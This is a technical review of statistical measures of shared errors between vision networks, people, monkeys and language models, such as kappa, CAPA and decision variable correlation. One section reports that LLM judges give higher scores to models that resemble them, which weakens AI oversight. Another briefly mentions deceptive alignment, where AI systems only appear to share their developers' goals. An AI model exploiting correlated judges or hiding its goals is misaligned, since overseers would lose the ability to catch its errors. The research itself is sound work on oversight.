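The inter-class result needs some caution, partly because the distance has no built-in correction for chance. A person who is 77.5% accurate on 1,280 images makes about 288 errors, little more than one for each of the 240 types. If two such observers were equally likely to make every type of error, sampling alone would produce a distance of about 0.5 between them. Real errors are more concentrated, which reduces this effect. The researchers also summed the networks' class probabilities within each category instead of averaging them, and this may have affected which wrong labels the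 networks gave.

Neither distance requires the observers to see the same images, which is convenient when only summary tables remain from an old experiment. But two models would look identical if they mislabeled entirely different cat images as "dog".

### Using the models' probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend error consistency to cover both the chosen label and the model's confidence in it. They call their measure chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

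```
CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

observed = average over images of Σ_k p1(k) × p2(k)
expected = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (K − 1)

p1(k), p2(k)  probability that each model gives to label k
a1, a2        average probability that each model gives to the right label
K             number of labels
```

The observed agreement is how often the models would give the same answer if each picked a label at random according to its probabilities. Suppose one model gives the cat photograph 20% for "cat", 70% for "dog" and 10% for "car", while the other gives 20%, 10% and 70%. Their agreement on this image is 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.18. If the second model gave the same probabilities as the first, their agreement would be 0.54.

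CAPA's expected agreement assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the other labels. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where the order of the options is arbitrary. It is less suitable for photographs, since most observers are more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a car. Two models with that tendency will have a positive CAPA even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

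Researchers can also use CAPA without probabilities, by assigning 1 to the chosen label and 0 to the others. Then a1 and a2 are the two observers' accuracies, and with only two labels CAPA equals error consistency. For the example with 1,000 images and 16 labels, expected agreement is 0.564. Both observers are wrong on 120 of the images. CAPA is 0.13 if they choose the same wrong label on none of these, 0.24 if on 48, and 0.40 if on all 120.

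When CAPA is computed from probabilities, a low value can mean only that the models are unsure. For example, a model that assigns 60% probability to the right answer on every two-option question has an observed and an expected agreement with itself of 0.52, so its CAPA is 0. Error consistency would be undefined here, because the model's top answer is always right.

### Similar models as judges and teachers

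Goel and colleagues developed CAPA to study what happens when language models judge or train other language models. A judge that shares a model's mistakes may well mark them as correct.

To test this, they used nine language models as judges of 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered the questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They calculated the CAPA between each judge and model from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

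Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is expected, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges.

Part of the remaining correlation may reflect better answers rather than bias. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well in free text compared with multiple choice, and five of the nine judges came from those families. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy doesn't remove this advantage.

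Error consistency, which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, correlated with judges' scores almost as strongly as CAPA did. In an appendix, Goel and colleagues report mean correlations of 0.85 for error consistency and 0.90 for CAPA.

Similarity was also a disadvantage in training. In "weak-to-strong" training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's answers. The researchers tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was greater on tasks where the two models were less similar (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap).

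A likely reason is that a teacher that makes different errors can supply knowledge the student lacks. The researchers checked this on test questions that the smaller model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on correct answers. After learning from the smaller model, the larger one answered 42.2% of these questions correctly.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models from a public leaderboard by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models were more similar in the more accurate groups. Grouping by accuracy kept large accuracy gaps from limiting the CAPA values. Greater confidence could explain part of the trend, since confident models can reach a higher CAPA. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because other similarity measures showed consistent trends.

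These results are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes biased scores or smaller gains, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Comparing the evidence behind a choice

In signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, an observer chooses between two categories by comparing a single quantity, the decision variable, with a threshold. For example, an observer might answer "cat" whenever its evidence for a cat over a dog exceeds the threshold. Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures how strongly two observers' decision variables are correlated across images, regardless of each observer's threshold.

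Kappa also depends on the thresholds. Suppose each of two observers is right whenever its evidence for the right answer exceeds its threshold, and their evidence is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation fixed, kappa is 0.33 if both are right on half the images, 0.25 if both are right on 90%, and 0.14 if one is right on 90% and the other on 50%.

Qian and colleagues estimate DVC from internal activity:

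1. Record each observer's response to every image, either from nerve cells or from the units in a network's second-to-last layer.
2. For two categories, compress the responses to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the categories.
3. Use each image's position along this direction as its decision variable.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables within each category, then average over all categories and pairs of categories.

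Noise in the recordings weakens the correlation, so the researchers split each observer's cells or units into two halves and apply a correction:

```
DVC = r_cross / r_self

r_cross  geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one
         observer and a half of the other
r_self   geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the
         same observer
```

If r_cross is 0.30 and the halves correlate at 0.8 in one observer and 0.5 in the other, r_self is 0.63 and DVC is 0.47.

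Researchers can also estimate DVC from behaviour, but only for two-way choices, so they can't use the 16-way answers in model-vs-human. In research on human depth perception, *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* divides each person's evidence into a part the image drives in both people, a part it drives in only one of them, and noise. Only the first part contributes to the correlation between people.

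Qian and colleagues used recordings from two macaque monkeys viewing 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. The recordings came from 100 nerve cells per monkey, in two brain areas involved in recognising objects. DVC was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 ± 0.05 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower DVC with the monkeys, and neither adversarial training nor larger training sets raised it. In the 2021 benchmark, by contrast, adversarial training and larger training sets were both associated with higher kappa between networks and people.

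Some of the DVC between networks and monkeys may come from simple properties of the images. Even the raw pixels had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other.

### Does kappa overstate how similar networks are?

Qian and colleagues also computed kappa on the monkey data, after training a simple classifier to turn each observer's activity into answers. Kappa was 0.23 ± 0.07 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys, and 0.13 ± 0.04 between networks and monkeys. In the 2020 experiment, networks had been far more consistent with one another than people were, and some pairs of networks had kappas above 0.7.

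The researchers attribute the high values partly to decision biases. Averaging a network's 1,000 class probabilities into 16 categories can make it choose a few categories too often. If two networks have the same bias, they will be right on the same categories and wrong on the rest.

This can have a large effect. Suppose two networks each recognise nine of the ten edge drawings in four categories and none in the other twelve. Even if their errors within those four categories are unrelated, their kappa across all 160 drawings will be 0.87. When Qian and colleagues replaced averaging with a trained classifier on the real edge drawings, the networks' answers became less biased and kappa between networks fell significantly.

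High kappas between networks on edge drawings depend partly on how researchers convert the networks' probabilities into answers, and the same could be true of other image sets. This weakens the claim that different networks recognise objects in nearly the same way.

However, the new classifier probably added errors of its own, which may be another reason kappa fell. With 160 drawings and five-fold cross-validation, it learned each category from about eight examples. Qian and colleagues also didn't repeat this test on the cue-conflict images, where kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711.

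The comparison with monkeys also has limits. The monkeys made no choices, so their "decisions" are predictions from 100 nerve cells in each animal, and the kappa of 0.22 comes from a single pair of monkeys. Noise may have lowered this value, since kappa doesn't correct for noise. DVC does, and it also showed that networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were.

Networks were less consistent with monkeys than monkeys were with each other, on both kappa and DVC. The original kappas between networks still correctly describe the answers the networks gave. Someone who averages two networks' probabilities will get their shared errors, whether those errors come from a bias or from similar evidence. DVC is better for studying how similarly two systems represent images, while kappa is more useful for predicting whether they will fail on the same images.

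### Other corrections for chance

Scott's pi and Gwet's AC1 are two other coefficients for agreement between raters. Both have the same form as kappa and differ only in the expected agreement. For right-or-wrong answers, the formulas in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* and *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* become:

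```
Cohen's kappa   expected = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)
Scott's pi      expected = m² + (1 − m)²
Gwet's AC1      expected = 2m(1 − m)

p1, p2  the two accuracies
m       their average
```

The choice of coefficient can change the result completely:

| Pair of observers | Kappa | Scott's pi | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% accurate, 74% agreement | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Both 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
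| ResNet-50 and people, cue-conflict images | 0.07 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Scott's pi assumes that both observers have the same underlying accuracy, so any difference in accuracy lowers the score. ResNet-50 gets a negative value with people because it is much less accurate, even though it shares more errors with them than independent observers would. Goel and colleagues based CAPA on Cohen's approach to avoid this penalty. Their example in favour of that approach has observers with 20% and 80% accuracy agreeing on half the images, which is impossible because such observers can agree on at most 40%.

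AC1 is popular in medicine because kappa can be low when one diagnosis is rare, even if raters agree on nearly every case. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, the same ratings of a personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Gwet argued that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. This limit doesn't suit error consistency, which is meant to correct for the frequent chance agreement between accurate observers, though it may suit doctors who agree because most patients clearly don't have the disorder. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

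### Choosing a measure

Reporting error consistency alongside one of the other measures is often worthwhile. Klein and colleagues point out that the bootstrap can also provide confidence intervals for CAPA and rescaled kappa.

| Question | Data needed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do two observers fail on the same images? | Right-or-wrong answers to the same images | Error consistency |
| When both fail, do they give the same wrong answer? | Chosen labels for the same images, with many shared errors | Misclassification agreement |
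| Do they confuse the same categories? | Number of errors for each true category and wrong label; the images may differ | Inter-class Jensen-Shannon distance |
| Do two models give more similar answers than their accuracies would produce? | Probabilities or chosen labels for the same images, and the right labels | CAPA |
| Does their evidence for one category over another vary in the same way across images? | Internal activity for the same labelled images, or answers to two-way choices | Decision variable correlation |
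| Do two raters agree when nobody knows the right label? | Chosen labels for the same images | Cohen's kappa on the labels, Scott's pi or Gwet's AC1 |

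## What low consistency says about robustness and reliability

A low kappa between a network and people is modest evidence that the network recognises objects differently, and very poor evidence that it lacks robustness. It is more useful for judging whether a person or a second model would catch the network's mistakes.

### Do different errors mean different strategies?

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but don't prove one. Two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so a kappa of 0 is supposed to show that their strategies differ.

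This reasoning holds for two sorting programs, which receive the same list and involve no chance, but it can fail for observers whose answers are partly random. For example, a program might draw a random number for each image and answer correctly 80% of the time. Two copies of it, drawing independently, would have the same strategy but an average kappa of 0.

A trained network usually gives the same answer to an image every time, but people don't, because they blink, lose concentration or click on the wrong icon. Athreya and Malladi reanalysed ten people's answers to 80 silhouettes, and kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Part of that range is sampling noise, since 80 images is a very small sample. Hardly anyone would conclude from a kappa of 0.150 that two people use different algorithms to recognise silhouettes, and the same caution should apply when comparing a person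 with a network.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues complained that the paper assumed a link between low consistency and different strategies without defending it. The reviewer asked what would happen if people and networks used very similar high-level strategies but differed in something as early as the representation of colour. They would then misclassify different images, and kappa would be low even though the later steps were nearly the same.

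The blur experiments in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* come close to testing this idea. Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's kappa with people without changing the network, so at least part of the original gap came from the input. Blur also changed which cues networks relied on. With strongly blurred images, an ordinary ResNet-101 chose shape over texture 80% of the time. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had retrained on noisy images for a similar effect reached 78%.

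Whether this refutes the 2020 conclusion depends on what counts as a strategy. People and networks do have different strategies if the term covers everything between the screen and the answer, because the human eye and early visual system remove fine detail that networks use. But much of the evidence for a difference disappears if the term covers only the processing after that stage. The paper defines a strategy as an algorithm but doesn't specify where the algorithm begins.

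A second reviewer pointed out that people and networks may have learned different tasks. The ImageNet photographs came from Flickr searches, and human raters then checked whether the object searched for was present. A network trained on them learns roughly how likely it is that a search for "dog" returned a given photograph and that a rater confirmed it. Participants in the experiment had to say what the picture showed. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the two tasks can have different answers. Two systems that recognize objects in the same general way could then make different errors because they had learned different tasks.

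The same reviewer objected to the large gap in accuracy, which keeps kappa low whatever strategies the observers use. Another reviewer went further and thought the accuracies alone disqualified the networks as models of human responses to these images, since people did best on edge drawings while the networks did better on silhouettes. That seems right. When one observer recognises 87% of the drawings and the other 14%, the difference in behaviour is clear without kappa, which is most informative when accuracies are similar.

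### Three checks for a low value

Before looking for an explanation of a low kappa, researchers should rule out two uninteresting ones, and they should do so in this order:

1. **Sampling noise.** Compute a confidence interval. If it includes values that would count as high, the experiment needs more images.
2. **The kappa ceiling.** Compute the highest kappa that the two accuracies allow. If this is also low, the value reflects the gap in accuracy and says little about which images each observer gets wrong.
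3. **A real difference in errors.** Compare the value with the kappa between two people on the same images. If it is clearly lower, the network's errors differ from people's more than people's errors differ from one another's.

Suppose a person is right on 80% of images, a network is right on 75%, and their kappa is 0.10. With 160 images, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.27, so their errors could be unrelated or fairly similar. With 1,600 images, it runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. These accuracies allow a kappa of up to 0.86, so they don't explain the low value. If two people have a kappa of 0.40 on the same images, the network does fail on different images than people do.

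The comparison in the third step has to use the same condition, because consistency between people varies a lot across conditions. When Xu and colleagues sorted the conditions of model-vs-human by how hard people found them, kappa between people was much lower in the hardest group, where people were at chance level. A low kappa between a network and a person is uninformative in that group, but it would be informative under strongly reduced contrast, where people still failed on the same images.

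The gap between people and models on model-vs-human passes the first check, since it remained after the bootstrap by Klein and colleagues. It passes the second only in some conditions. When all three checks point to a real difference, researchers need a new experiment to find its cause. They can blur the images, change how they convert the network's probabilities into answers, or retrain the network on another task, and then see whether kappa rises.

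### Does low consistency with people mean low robustness?

A model that classified every distorted image correctly would be perfectly robust, but its kappa with people would be 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and consistency with people on model-vs-human. The highest achievable consistency peaks at 67% accuracy and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Above 67%, a model that keeps getting more robust must eventually become less consistent with people.

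Among real models, accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. Their correlation is about 0.53 across the 52 models whose scores Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. The next table shows how far the two rankings can diverge, with consistency ranks taken from the reanalysis by Klein and colleagues.

| Model | Rank in accuracy | Rank in consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 1 | 43 |
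| CLIP | 3 | 1 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50x4 | 10 | 38 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 12 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 31 | 19 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 43 | 5 |
| InsDis | 48 | 52 |

Differences of a few places in these rankings aren't meaningful, because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. For example, Noisy Student is 43rd in the reanalysis but would be 45th by the rounded kappas from 2021, because two other networks are ahead of it by 0.006 or less. The contrasts in the table are much larger.

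The clearest comparison is between SimCLR, a network that learned from unlabelled photographs, and BiT-M, which learned from 14 million labelled ones. Both are about 67% accurate on the distorted images, but SimCLR's kappa with people is 0.179 and BiT-M's is 0.252. Anyone who used consistency to judge robustness would wrongly conclude that BiT-M is more robust.

### Noisy Student and the direction of the gap

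Noisy Student is now second on the *modelvshuman* accuracy list, behind a version of ViT-22B that scores 84%. Noisy Student's kappa with people is 0.169, about as low as AlexNet's. The reasons are probably different, since Noisy Student is more accurate than people and AlexNet is much less accurate.

Noisy Student's low kappa may come partly from its high accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues report that its average squared difference from human accuracy is 0.040, which corresponds to a typical gap of 20 percentage points. A BiT-M network has the same average difference but a kappa of 0.228. Accuracy could still explain some of the difference between the two networks, because the maximum possible kappa depends on the direction of the gap as well as its size. If a person is right on 72% of images, the maximum is 0.59 for a model that is 20 points worse and 0.37 for one that is 20 points better.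 A model that is usually more accurate than people therefore has less room for a high kappa than one that is usually less accurate.

In 2021, accuracy predicted consistency on five image sets where people beat most models, but it did not on the other twelve. The same arithmetic may explain this difference. Geirhos and colleagues interpreted the result on the five sets as a sign that better generalisation leads to more human-like errors.

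If people are right on 80% of images and a model improves from 40% to 60%, its maximum possible kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.55. Its actual kappa will probably rise too, even if its errors don't become more human-like in any other way. If people are right on 50% of images and a model improves from 60% to 80%, the maximum falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If kappa stays the same in that case, the model may have come closer to the human pattern of errors relative to what its accuracy allows. The flat result on twelve sets is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting difference than it looks, and the rise on five sets is weaker evidence of progress.

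Results for newer models are similar. On the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found a rank correlation of only 0.38 between accuracy and consistency with people across 45 models. In 37% of pairs, the more accurate model was less consistent with people. The four models that beat people in accuracy and still matched the consistency between people were all commercial. Claude Opus 4.6 led them, and the strongest kappas were between 0.54 and 0.59. A model can evidently be highly accurate and still make human-like errors when the task leaves enough errors for models and people to share.

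### Human-like errors in fragile networks

Unlike Noisy Student, adversarial training combined high consistency with people and reduced robustness to ordinary distortions. The two most strongly trained versions of ResNet-50 ranked fifth and sixth of 52 in consistency with people, despite their reduced accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues report that the stronger the training, the more easily ordinary distortions disrupted the network. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

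These networks are robust to the tiny changes they were trained to resist, but fragile under large changes that nobody designed to fool them. Calling a network robust is therefore incomplete without specifying the distortion. Kappa between a network and people doesn't show which distortions the network tolerates, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it tolerates rotation has to rotate some images and measure accuracy.

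### How much does accuracy explain the gain from shape training?

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues list how often networks with different amounts of training on painting-style photographs chose the shape in cue-conflict images:

| Shape choices among all shape or texture choices | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

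The paper concludes that networks that use shape make more human-like errors. But relying on shape also raises accuracy on these images. The paper doesn't list the accuracies of the retrained networks, so the size of that increase has to be estimated.

A standard ResNet-50 was right on 18% of the images. Shape made up 21.4% of its shape or texture choices, so it must have chosen either the shape or the texture category on about 84% of images. If the network in the last row did so equally often, its accuracy was about 68%. If it did so on only 60% of images, its accuracy was about 49%.

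The odds ratio between ResNet-50 and people is about 3 on these images. If this ratio stayed fixed and only the network's accuracy rose, kappa would be about 0.19 at 49% accuracy and 0.23 at 68%. The measured kappa was 0.195, so higher accuracy alone could explain the entire increase.

The network's shape choices are direct evidence that the training still taught it to use the cue that people use. Kappa adds little to that evidence. Adversarial training is better evidence that a change in training can make errors more human-like, because kappa rose while accuracy fell.

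### When different errors are an advantage

For someone who wants to catch mistakes, a low kappa is good news. If two observers are equally accurate, a simple formula gives the share of one observer's errors that the other gets right:

```
share caught = accuracy × (1 − kappa)
```

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate show how much this matters:

| Kappa | Share of the first classifier's errors that the second gets right | Images both get wrong |
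|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 7.3% |

At a kappa of 0.7, which is typical of some pairs of ImageNet networks on altered images, the second classifier also gets wrong almost three quarters of the images that the first one gets wrong. The formula gives an upper limit on what the pair can achieve, because someone still has to decide which classifier is right when they disagree.

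Shared errors weaken larger ensembles in the same way. Most recent evidence comes from language models and forecasting rather than images. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Including weaker models also lowers the vote's accuracy, but it can't fully explain the shortfall, because fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time and failed independently would reach about 98% by majority vote.

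The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions and concludes that the group collectively knows the answers. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. In one comparison, averaging the 15 models didn't reduce their bias, although independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. To check whether a faulty answer key was responsible, the researchers removed the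 5.5% of questions they had flagged as possibly mislabelled, but this hardly changed the shared errors.

According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining 28 models of COVID-19 cases and deaths could have improved forecasts by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, but the actual improvement was 34%. Many of the models fell into a few families with nearly identical errors, so the ensemble contained far fewer than 28 independent forecasts.

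Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. In the study of Fermi questions, by contrast, models from the same family were not distinguishably more similar to each other than to models from other families. Anyone building an ensemble should therefore measure the overlap in errors on their own task rather than infer it from who developed the models.

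### People and models as a team

People often complement a model better than another model does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people with language models on questions about AI safety. The groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and the model 65.3%. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for two models. Correlation and kappa are nearly the same at these accuracies, so the formula above implies that people would be right on roughly 38% of a model's errors and a second model on roughly 26%.

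Someone who always knew which member of a pair to believe would have scored 78.1% to 79.1% with a person and a model, and 74.9% with two models. These are best-case figures that no real team can count on. The advantage of pairing a person with a model also varied by topic. People corrected the model relatively often on questions about deceptive alignment, in which AI systems only appear to share their developers' goals. On questions about bias and fairness, the model was more often the one that was right.

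*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted questions by whether the person, the AI, both or neither was right. Cases where a person could correct the AI were relatively rare, so the gain from a team depended on the difficult step of recognising those cases and sending them to a person. On one dataset, Hidden Agenda, the errors of people and AI hardly overlapped. A reviewer could use such a pattern by knowing in advance which kinds of question each side handled badly, but not by following a fixed rule such as "always trust the person".

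Even a moderate correlation between errors can remove the benefit of combining two predictors when one is much more accurate. Suppose a model and a person both forecast a number, without bias, and the model's typical error is half as large as the person's. A weighted average of their forecasts can improve on the model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions like this one and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of real forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model err in the opposite direction from people had little success.

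In the image studies, blurring the input made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy. That change would help someone who wants a model of human vision, but it would make it harder to rely on a person to catch the network's errors, because the network would make more of them and the person would be more likely to make the same ones.

### Reading accuracy and consistency together

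A high kappa between a network and people makes the network's failures easier to predict, as with the foggy street scenes, but harder to catch. A driver who struggles in the same fog may be unable to correct the network, while anyone watching can spot an error on a scene that looks clear. Whether a high or low kappa is safer depends on whether a person checks every image or steps in only when conditions look bad.

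The next table assumes a narrow confidence interval for kappa. "High" and "low" refer to accuracy on the distorted images. The natural standard for kappa is its value between two people in the same condition.

| Accuracy | Kappa with people | What an evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model is robust to these distortions. Many of its remaining errors are on images that people also find hard, so a human checker will miss a good share of them. |
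| High | Low | The model is robust to these distortions. If the kappa ceiling is low, kappa adds almost nothing. If the ceiling is high, the few errors will often surprise people, who can correct many of them. |
| Low | High | The model is not robust to these distortions, but people struggle with the same images. A human checker will help little, and better images may help more than a second opinion. |
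| Low | Low | The model is not robust to these distortions. If people do well, the ceiling is low, and they can correct most errors. If people also do badly, the two fail on different images and may be able to help each other. |

The third combination can occur only where people are inaccurate too, because a high kappa requires similar accuracies. In the fourth, a low kappa may not matter. If a person is right on 95% of images and a model on 40%, the person must be right on at least 92% of the images the model gets wrong, whatever their kappa.
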